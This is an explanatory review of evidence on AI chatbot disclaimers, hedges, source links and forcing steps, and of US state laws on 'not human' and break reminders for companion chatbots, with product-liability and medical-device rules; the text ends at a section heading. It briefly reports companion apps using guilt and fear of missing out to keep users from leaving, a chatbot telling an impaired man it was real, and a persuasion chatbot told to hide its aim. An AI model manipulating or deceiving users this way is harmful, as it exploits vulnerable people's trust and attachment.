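On the jars, no intervention improved the ratio. People who saw the disclaimer were less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright (21%, compared with 32%), but also less likely to adopt a good one (39%, compared with 47%), although the second difference could be due to chance. If the chatbot were right four times out of five, the 8-point drop for good estimates would outweigh the 11-point drop for bad ones, leaving people worse off.

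In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier test on a real assignment. In spring 2024, 199 students in a university databases course could consult a chatbot tutor, which for some of them was set to end each answer with a caution about its accuracy. The first question was hard, and the tutor often explained it badly. Students who revised their answers to it after consulting the tutor lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 with the disclaimers and 0.14 without. If the disclaimers had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time. The students with disclaimers also changed fewer of their answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

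The paper concludes that disclaimers improved performance, but these figures don't support a claim that strong. Because the tutor was mostly misleading on this question, a student who ignored it completely would have done well. The study can't show whether the disclaimers would also have discouraged students from following good advice.

No student mentioned the disclaimers in the comments afterwards. Several asked for citations or accuracy figures, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistake would count against the tutor and not the student.

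### Doubt about a particular answer

In both of these experiments, the caution came with every answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, tested what happens when a chatbot expresses doubt about only some answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the eight, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

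| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

The improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, but the one from impersonal hedges was not.

People without the AI did best largely because the AI was wrong so often. On questions the AI got right, people using it without hedges answered 88.5% correctly, compared with 77.9% for people without it. On questions it got wrong, they answered 33.0% correctly, compared with 64.7%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people treated it the same way, reweighting these figures gives about 77% correct with the AI and 75% without.

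The same adjustment makes the hedges look less useful. Kim and colleagues had placed them at random on both right and wrong answers. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the engine got right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the engine got wrong. For an engine that is right 80% of the time, participants' overall accuracy would fall from 82.5% to 81.8%. With impersonal hedges, it would fall from 82.4% to 76.1%.

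This comparison may not capture a wider benefit of first-person hedges. People who saw them also did better on unhedged wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge (43.6% compared with 33.0%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general.

A chatbot that hedged only when it was wrong would do better, but only to a point, since people in the first-person group still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that carried a hedge. Makers also can't count on a chatbot to hedge when it should. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten fictional cases, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost uncorrelated with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

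First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the search engine, but impersonal ones did not. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to choose the weaker, impersonal wording.

### Sources and contradictions

Another option is to give people something to check an answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was again wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

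Explanations alone made people follow more advice, both when it was right (from 67% to 78%) and when it was wrong (from 78% to 83%). Sources had a better effect, as the table shows. The table also includes the disclaimer from the LSAT experiment and the medical hedges.

| What was added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed disclaimer, LSAT questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
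| Fixed disclaimer, jar estimates adopted outright | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% |
| First-person hedge on an answer | 92% → 89% | 56% → 48% |
| Impersonal hedge on an answer | 95% → 83% | 67% → 52% |
| Sources, for answers without an explanation | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Sources, for answers with an explanation | 78% → 80% | 83% → 77% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because only the disclaimer rows leave out people who already agreed with the advice. Still, messages tied to a particular answer did not clearly beat fixed ones. The difference between sources and hedges was more consistent. Sources moved both rates in the right direction, while hedges lowered both. A source gives the user a way to resolve doubt, which a hedge only adds. Being able to check also helped in the laboratory experiments on alarms.

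The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and broken or irrelevant links would presumably help much less. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the web pages that 199 people visited while answering six questions with a chatbot's help. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked and others never did. A permanent disclaimer urging people to verify important information may therefore mostly reach those who would have checked anyway.

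A contradiction in a chatbot's explanation can warn users that the answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance and only for certain questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, software that highlighted contradictions would at least point to a specific problem in a specific answer.

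### Making people think first

A product can also require some effort before the user gets or accepts the advice, such as giving their own answer first or waiting through a delay. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested them on nutrition decisions and reported that they can reduce overreliance. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the same study found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were more likely to overrely.

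The LSAT and jar experiment later tested this idea with a group that had to work out the recommended answer. On the LSAT questions, this group followed wrong advice 37% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the plain advice. That drop was larger than the one the disclaimer produced, and much less likely to be due to chance. The group also followed right advice somewhat less often (58%, compared with 66%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

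The drawback was clearer with the jars. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Participants had to finish a calculation to get the chatbot's estimate, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Participants also spent far longer on the advice. A user of a mostly accurate chatbot would face these drawbacks on every question, including the many where the advice was right.

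Everyone in that experiment had to answer alone before seeing any advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this step itself forces people to think. The experiment therefore tested the disclaimer only on people who had already thought about the question, and it could have less effect on someone who goes straight to the chatbot.

### Are general warnings the weakest option?

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff. It concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

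The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 3 of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning. One was the LSAT experiment, where the disclaimer did better on the ratio than the more elaborate interventions. Another used sources and general disclaimers to try to protect people from AI-generated misinformation. The source-focused intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims.

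The remaining study is more relevant to the permanent disclaimer under the chat box than any experiment with a new sentence inside the answer, because it used the standard wording that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Medical students who saw this warning took the chatbot's diagnostic advice no differently from students who did not, though one null result can't rule out a modest effect.

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in giving people descriptions of where a system tends to fail. In one study, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A maker can write them only if it knows where its product fails, and they go out of date whenever the model changes.

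### Do disclaimers raise trust?

A stronger criticism is that disclaimers backfire. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that some people take an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and therefore trust the system more. In Todkar's survey, 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI systems, with either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold, or in a banner at the top.

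The ratings don't support the claim that disclaimers raise trust. The paper doesn't compare trust with and without a disclaimer, and the disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. That question was also a poor measure, because even when there was no disclaimer, people rated its influence at 3.12 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.40 in the highest-scoring version. The claim rests on open comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

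Some people probably do trust a system more when it hedges. In the medical experiment, a few participants thought the search engine expressed doubt to appear thoughtful or protect its credibility. On average, though, hedges did not significantly increase trust in that study, and first-person hedges made participants less willing to use the system. The effect could still matter if the few people who show it are also the most inclined to overrely, but neither study examined this.

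### Whether disclaimers fade

None of these experiments followed users for weeks. The median participant finished the LSAT and jar experiment in under ten minutes and saw at most four disclaimers. The two experiments by Kim and colleagues took about 20 and 15 minutes, and the classroom study covered a single assignment.

Bo and colleagues suggest that a fixed disclaimer may stop working as people get used to it, but they did not test this. The claim rests on other settings, mainly the app-store experiment. A chatbot disclaimer might well lose its effect faster than the static warnings in that experiment, since it appears more often and requires no response. It might also have had little effect from the start. The null result among medical students does not show whether they had grown used to ChatGPT's warning or had never paid attention to it.

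The two-week trial of safety labels by Elangovan and colleagues comes closest to a longer test, but those labels concerned particular replies.

To find out, researchers would have to give regular users a chatbot with or without a disclaimer for a month or more and plant errors among its answers throughout. A chatbot maker with millions of users could run this trial far more easily than a university, though it would have to choose harmless errors or correct them promptly.

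### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, models were producing fewer of them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each one three times. It counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

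| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---:|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline also appears when only OpenAI's models are compared. Their disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were uneven across topics, appearing in 81% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines.

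For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four models from 2025 would be about 10%, which would make the decline much smaller.

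Sharma and colleagues reached the models through programming interfaces, so their count does not cover the standing disclaimer on a chatbot's own website. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, and a later study suggests that counting it makes a large difference. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 questions from patients in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier count, explicitly advised seeing a professional in 89% of its answers. The later study's questions also differed, since the patients were describing symptoms that no doctor had yet examined.

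Other counts vary just as widely. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which included newer models such as ChatGPT 5, found health disclaimers in 83% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 97% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found them in 12% or fewer of its answers about mammograms. Anyone claiming that medical disclaimers have vanished therefore needs to specify the model, the kind of question and what wording counts as a disclaimer.

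Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They counted how often models included disclaimers but did not test whether disclaimers protect anyone, and they found that models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer. Based on the two rates, a blanket disclaimer does the most harm on an accurate model, although the serious harm a medical error can cause is a reason to include one.

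Advice to see a doctor has an advantage over "I am not a doctor" because it gives the user something to do. It can also be matched to the patient's symptoms, which a fixed disclaimer cannot. In July 2025, all four models recommended professional care more strongly when the symptoms were more urgent. Reis and colleagues examined only the answers, so it is unknown how many patients would have acted on the advice.

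## Break reminders and "not human" notices in companion chatbots

A companion chatbot acts as a user's friend, confidant or romantic partner. It remembers earlier conversations, asks how the user is feeling and answers at any hour. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and people also confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several US states now require makers to remind users that the companion isn't human, and some also require advice to take a break. Legislators want these reminders to affect how attached users become to the chatbot and how long they spend with it, whereas an accuracy disclaimer concerns whether to believe an answer.

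Suicides linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI prompted much of this legislation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. In the opening findings of *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Washington State Legislature also expressed fears that minors would become emotionally dependent or see sexual material. A later clause deals with companion chatbots that draw users away from family and friends.

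The average harm from companions is less clear. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But an average over only 183 participants could easily hide serious harm to one or two of them.

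### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and carrying on a personal dialogue. The definition in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* excludes products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general chatbot could argue that the law doesn't apply.

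*Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to tell every user, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though it need not do so more than once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The section has no provision on taking breaks and no separate rule for minors.

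The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. An adult who downloads an app advertised as an AI friend might therefore never see one. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the app must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human.

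Washington and Oregon passed their laws in March 2026. The table draws on the statutes and on Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| State | In force | "Not human" notice for adults | Periodic notice for minors | Advice to take a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start and every three hours | Same as for adults | No |
| California | January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Every three hours | Minors only |
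| Washington | January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour | No |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human | Every three hours | Minors only |

The rules for minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age. California's apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Washington's also cover any companion directed at minors, and Oregon's apply if the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor. A 15-year-old who enters a false birth date could miss the break reminder in California but get it in Oregon if the conversation often mentioned homework and teachers.

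Legislators have proposed similar notices elsewhere, including in Illinois, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot makers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### Duties that change the product

The same laws also contain duties that don't depend on the user heeding a notice. California, Washington and Oregon each require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol includes another message, a referral to a crisis line, but operators must also keep the companion from producing content that encourages self-harm.

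Washington has the most extensive rules on how companion chatbots behave towards minors. Operators must take reasonable measures against eight kinds of manipulation, including praising minors excessively to foster attachment, imitating a romantic partner, encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents and asking them to buy things to maintain the relationship. A chatbot also may not act lonely or abandoned when a minor wants to end the conversation.

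An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The tactics included appeals to guilt and hints that the user would miss out, and they significantly increased engagement. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that users be able to leave without guilt or emotional pressure.

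Makers can also control how strongly a companion seeks a relationship. In experiments reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), relationship-seeking versions of an AI raised every measure of attachment, and the effect peaked at a moderate setting. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, according to the paper, but these results show that it depends partly on how the AI is designed.

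A break reminder competes with this design. If the app recommends a break and the character then pleads with the user to stay, the character has the advantage because the user came to talk to it. California requires break reminders for minors and Washington prohibits the pleading with minors, but neither state does both.

An earlier version of California's bill required notices for all users at the start of an interaction and every three hours, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill, and neither provision is in the law.

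Oduro (2026) objects in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* that laws of this kind rarely restrict a companion's design except for minors. Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro works, found in interviews that chatbots could deepen distress or detachment from reality in users of any age.

### The case for a reminder

Some supporters of the notices don't think users are confused about what they are talking to. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it like a human anyway. He expected the reminder to interrupt that process before people became emotionally attached. The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* reprints, likewise listed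 the notices under "Interrupt extended use". The American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in regular reminders.

The notices are cheap and quick to introduce. A company can add one without retraining its model or reading users' conversations, and in New York it doesn't have to find out how old its users are. New York gave companies 180 days to comply. Adults can keep talking if they want to, which matters because some people find comfort in these conversations.

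Some users are confused about whether a chatbot is human. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) describes a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot that had told him it was real. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites an assessment of AI toys that found young children can't reliably tell AI from people. A written notice is little use to a child who can't read, though a spoken one might help.

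In a case like the man's, a notice would have contradicted the chatbot, and he might have believed the chatbot. Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human or denying the notice, whether the user is an adult or a minor.

### The argument that reminders do harm

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that the reminders may be useless or even harmful. Their opinion paper draws on earlier research about attachment and about what people tell chatbots, and they did not test a reminder.

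Their first point is that most users already know they are talking to an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real*, that their earlier study had found people forming long friendships and romances with Replika while fully aware that it was an AI. Data & Society's interviews also suggest this, as do the interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) with 21 people who had perceived empathy in a chatbot. Most of them did not think an AI could care about them, yet they told it highly sensitive things because it seemed to understand and help.

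Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also deepen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users expressed dependency after disclosing their problems to a companion and receiving support. In a small experiment, however, the 22 participants disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. Neither study tested whether a reminder changes what people disclose to a companion they have used for months.

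Third, a notice may cause distress. An isolated person may draw comfort from a companion and also be sad that it isn't a person, and the notice reminds them of that. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad" about venting to an AI for lack of anyone else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could lead a vulnerable person to think of suicide as a way to join the companion, and they cite the last message of a young person who died. One message can't show how often people think this way, or that a notice would prompt it. Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved erratically, but a sudden change in a companion's personality may be much more upsetting than a notice.

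The wording of the notice could matter a great deal. A New York State Senate bill would have required companies to state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Campos-Castillo described this as part of the law in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), but the enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Companies can therefore choose gentler words, and part of the criticism applies to a sentence that New York doesn't require.

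The first two points are also in some tension. If users already know that the companion isn't human, they learn nothing new from a reminder, so it is not obvious why a reminder would make them confide more. It could do so only by bringing that fact to mind at the right moment. Bores relies on the same mechanism when he argues that a reminder interrupts attachment. He and the critics agree that being reminded of a fact is different from knowing it, but they expect reminders to have opposite effects.

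They might both be right about different users. Someone who has drifted into treating a companion as a person might pull back after seeing the notice, while someone who chose it because it wasn't a person might be reassured or hurt. An average over all users could then show no effect even though the notice helped some and harmed others.

People who share the critics' doubts disagree about what to do instead. Oduro accepts that most users know what they are talking to, but wants regular reminders, including during emotionally heavy exchanges, that also describe the companion's limits and the signs of dependence. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) suggests that legislators consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt users in those same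 conversations, and Laestadius wants research on when to pause the reminders.

### The nearest direct test

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to see or not see "not human" reminders and then measured their attachment. The closest experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), concerns political persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the label, the banner and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and to hide its aim.

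| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to people's warmth towards the chatbot. Any effect on warmth was smaller than about 5 points out of 100 in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but at least 98% of the people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI.

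This supports the critics' first point and gives some reason to doubt the other two, because a label that changed so little is unlikely to have deepened attachment or caused much distress. However, participants talked about public policy for only two to six turns, with a chatbot that was new to them. Warmth towards a campaign's chatbot differs from attachment to a companion, and the experiment did not study isolated or distressed people. A banner that stays on screen also doesn't interrupt anyone, and Bores expects reminders to work by interrupting people.

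The instructions halved the chatbot's influence because they told people something they didn't know. The equivalent for a companion chatbot might be a notice that the app is designed to keep the user talking, if that is true. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of even their successful disclosure may weaken with repetition.

Laestadius gave Kokal two reasons why direct evidence is scarce. An ethics board is unlikely to approve experiments on people in emotional crisis, and the companies hold the data on real use. The new laws will make little of that data public. California's annual reports, which begin in July 2027, must include the number of crisis referrals but need not include how many people closed the app after a reminder. A company could still legally run a trial in New York by randomly assigning adult users to get a reminder every hour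 or every three hours, because the state's law requires one at least every three hours.

### Break reminders that nobody required

Some makers added reminders before any law applied to them. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users after an hour-long session, and OpenAI added its break pop-up to ChatGPT in August 2025. Neither company appears to have published how many people stop when they see the message, or how soon they come back.

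After lawsuits and bad publicity, Character.AI decided to bar people under 18 from open-ended chats, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025). *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction and loss of skills, classes a suggestion to stop as a soft measure and an enforced time quota as a hard one. Barring an age group is stricter than either. It also takes away whatever benefit teenagers got from the chats, and it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

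Online gambling offers better measurements. In 2014, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. Hardly anyone had stopped at that point without the message, and about nine times as many people stopped with it. In a 2015 study of 1.6 million sessions, Auer and Griffiths found that 0.67% of the sessions that reached the pop-up ended after a simple message. A version that told players how unusual it was to play so long, and corrected common false beliefs about gambling, raised this to 1.39%.

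Social media companies have tried time prompts too. TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. In the company's own tests, average use fell by about 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents NPR reported in October 2024.

These figures suggest that a break reminder users can dismiss will make very few of them stop immediately. The figures may not transfer exactly to companion chatbots. Gamblers have a stronger reason to quit than chatbot users do, because stopping also ends their losses. But conversations pause naturally more often than a feed of short videos does, and someone who ignores the reminder may still end the conversation ten minutes later. Neither study measured whether people felt worse after the message, which is the critics' main worry about companions. The studies also don't show whether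 reminders make people less attached, since a reminder can at most shorten a session.

### What a three-hour interval can reach

Most conversations probably end long before the three-hour notice. Character.AI's users spent an average of 93 minutes a day in the app in September 2024, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by The Washington Post. Even in one sitting, that would be only about half the interval. Companion users are unusually heavy users, spending nearly four times as long with their chatbots as people spend with chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to the review *Human 2.0*.

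Only people with extremely long sessions will therefore see the reminder. That may be reasonable, since the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average in the M.I.T. study that OpenAI worked on. A rare message is also more likely to stay effective, as Chrome's certificate warning did. Washington's hourly notice for minors will reach more of them, but they will also get used to it sooner.

But a long session is only one form of heavy use. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants who felt dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. How often people used a chatbot, and how that changed over time, seemed a better sign of possible dependence than session length.

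Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot six times a day for 50 minutes each time, or five hours in total. If every pause resets the clock, no session lasts long enough to trigger California's break reminder or Washington's hourly notice. Washington would still require a notice at the start of each conversation, so she would see six a day, while New York would require one a day. If pauses don't reset the clock, she would get California's reminder once, during the fourth conversation.

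California's law leaves unclear which reading is right. It refers to "continuing" interactions but, as Gluck points out, doesn't define how long a pause must be to restart the count. An operator who wanted to show as few reminders as possible could treat a few minutes' silence as the end of an interaction.

A shorter interval would help only if sessions lasted long enough to reach it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists an earlier design that interrupted people after 20 minutes and asked whether they wanted to leave or continue. That would reach all six of the teenager's conversations, but it would also interrupt her six times a day. A rule based on total daily time, or on a sharp rise in the number of visits, would fit her pattern of use better, but the operator would have to track that pattern, which a simple timer does not require.

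## What the law asks before a warning may stand in for a redesign

The state laws on companion chatbots require reminders but don't require operators to show that the reminders work. Other rules govern when a maker may rely on a warning at all. US product liability law, medical device regulation and the EU's AI Act all favor a safer design over a warning, but they differ on who has to prove what. US recall law, which governed the Autopilot remedy, states no such preference.

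| Rules | Who must show whether a redesign is feasible? | Must the maker show that the warning works? | What happens if it doesn't work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US product liability | Usually the injured person | No | The maker pays damages if a safer design was reasonable |
| US medical devices | The maker | Often, by testing it with users | The regulator can ask for changes or refuse permission to sell |
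| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The maker | Not expressly | The regulator can order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| US vehicle recalls | Nobody | No | The regulator can order further action, or the maker may owe a replacement or refund |

### Product liability: from comment j to comment l

Each US state has its own law on when an injured person can recover damages from a product's maker. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises these laws in its Restatements of Torts. Courts aren't bound by the Restatements but often adopt them.

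Under comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, from 1965, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do so is not defective. Makers could therefore argue that a good warning excused a dangerous design. The same assumption also helped injured people when a maker had given no warning, because courts in many states presumed that they would have obeyed one.

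The Third Restatement, from 1998, takes the opposite position on design. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes comment l to section 2 of the Restatement: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." A maker must design out a risk if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave much of that risk in place. The comment's reasons match several steps of the C-HIP model. A warning may never reach users, and they may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow it.

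In a Texas case described in FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, a man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, with a picture of an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. He mounted the tyre anyway, and it exploded, causing permanent brain damage. The maker had a strong defence under comment j, since the tyre was safe for anyone who followed the warning. But other manufacturers already used a safer design, and in 1998 the Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective.

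Under the second half of comment l, adequate warnings will normally be enough if no safer design is reasonable. Whether a warning is adequate depends mostly on its content and prominence, so a maker can win even if nine out of ten users ignore it. The outcome therefore often depends on whether a safer design was feasible.

In most states, the injured person has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is a heavy burden when the product is a language model and the maker holds nearly all the evidence about other possible designs. But in Minnesota, the injured person can start a design case without proving a feasible alternative, as Steenson (1998) explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*. In California, once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits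 outweigh its risks. A California appeals court decision quoted by Alexi, a legal research service, treats a warning as one factor in that balance.

These rules fit products already in use less well. Under the Third Restatement, courts judge a design as of the time of sale. After the sale, a seller may have a duty to warn about a danger it discovers, but it generally has no duty to recall the product unless the government orders it to or it has begun a recall voluntarily. So tort law may require only a warning for a product already sold, even where it would have required a redesign before the sale. These rules are harder to apply to a chatbot, because the company supplies it afresh every day and can change it at any time. Courts are also still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of Character.AI go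 ahead.

### Medical devices: test the warning on users

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, follows much the same order as "design, guard, warn". According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, the preferred option is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as a single-use device that nobody can reuse. Protective measures come next, and information for safety comes last.

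A message's rank in this order is not always clear. The Johner Institute, which advises device makers, classes a pop-up about two interacting drugs as information, the lowest rank. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists warning screens and low-battery alerts as protective measures, the middle rank. A maker could therefore move its pop-up up a rank by calling it an alert.

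A message's classification matters less if the maker has to test the message, and FDA recommends testing every risk control, whatever its rank. Before the test, the maker defines success on each critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if the user gets it wrong. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users then perform these tasks with the final design under realistic conditions. The maker's employees generally may not take part, and participants may not talk through what they are doing, because people don't do that in ordinary use.

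If test participants make errors on critical tasks and the maker responds by rewriting the instructions or adding training, FDA requires new test data showing that the change reduced the risk. None of the other three bodies of rules comes as close to demanding evidence that a warning changes behaviour.

Such a test is still a weak check on a repeated warning. If 1 user in 10 would make a dangerous mistake, the chance that none of 15 participants makes it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. Participants also use the device for only a session or so, which is too short to show the kind of decline seen over three weeks in the app-store experiment. FDA acknowledges that what people learn in training can fade, but in its 2016 guidance it doesn't ask makers to repeat the test months later.

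The guidance is also not binding, although a maker that departs from it has to satisfy FDA in some other way. In May 2026, FDA issued separate guidance on when a maker should submit its test results. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a maker changing the user interface or labelling of a device already on the market should consider whether the change affects a critical task. Adding a warning would be such a change. Even if the change affects a critical task, the maker may be able to leave the results out because the interface is simple, has a long history of use or already has adequate risk controls. Lenz advises companies to have the results ready anyway, since FDA's reviewers expect to see them.

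### The AI Act: design first, but not yet

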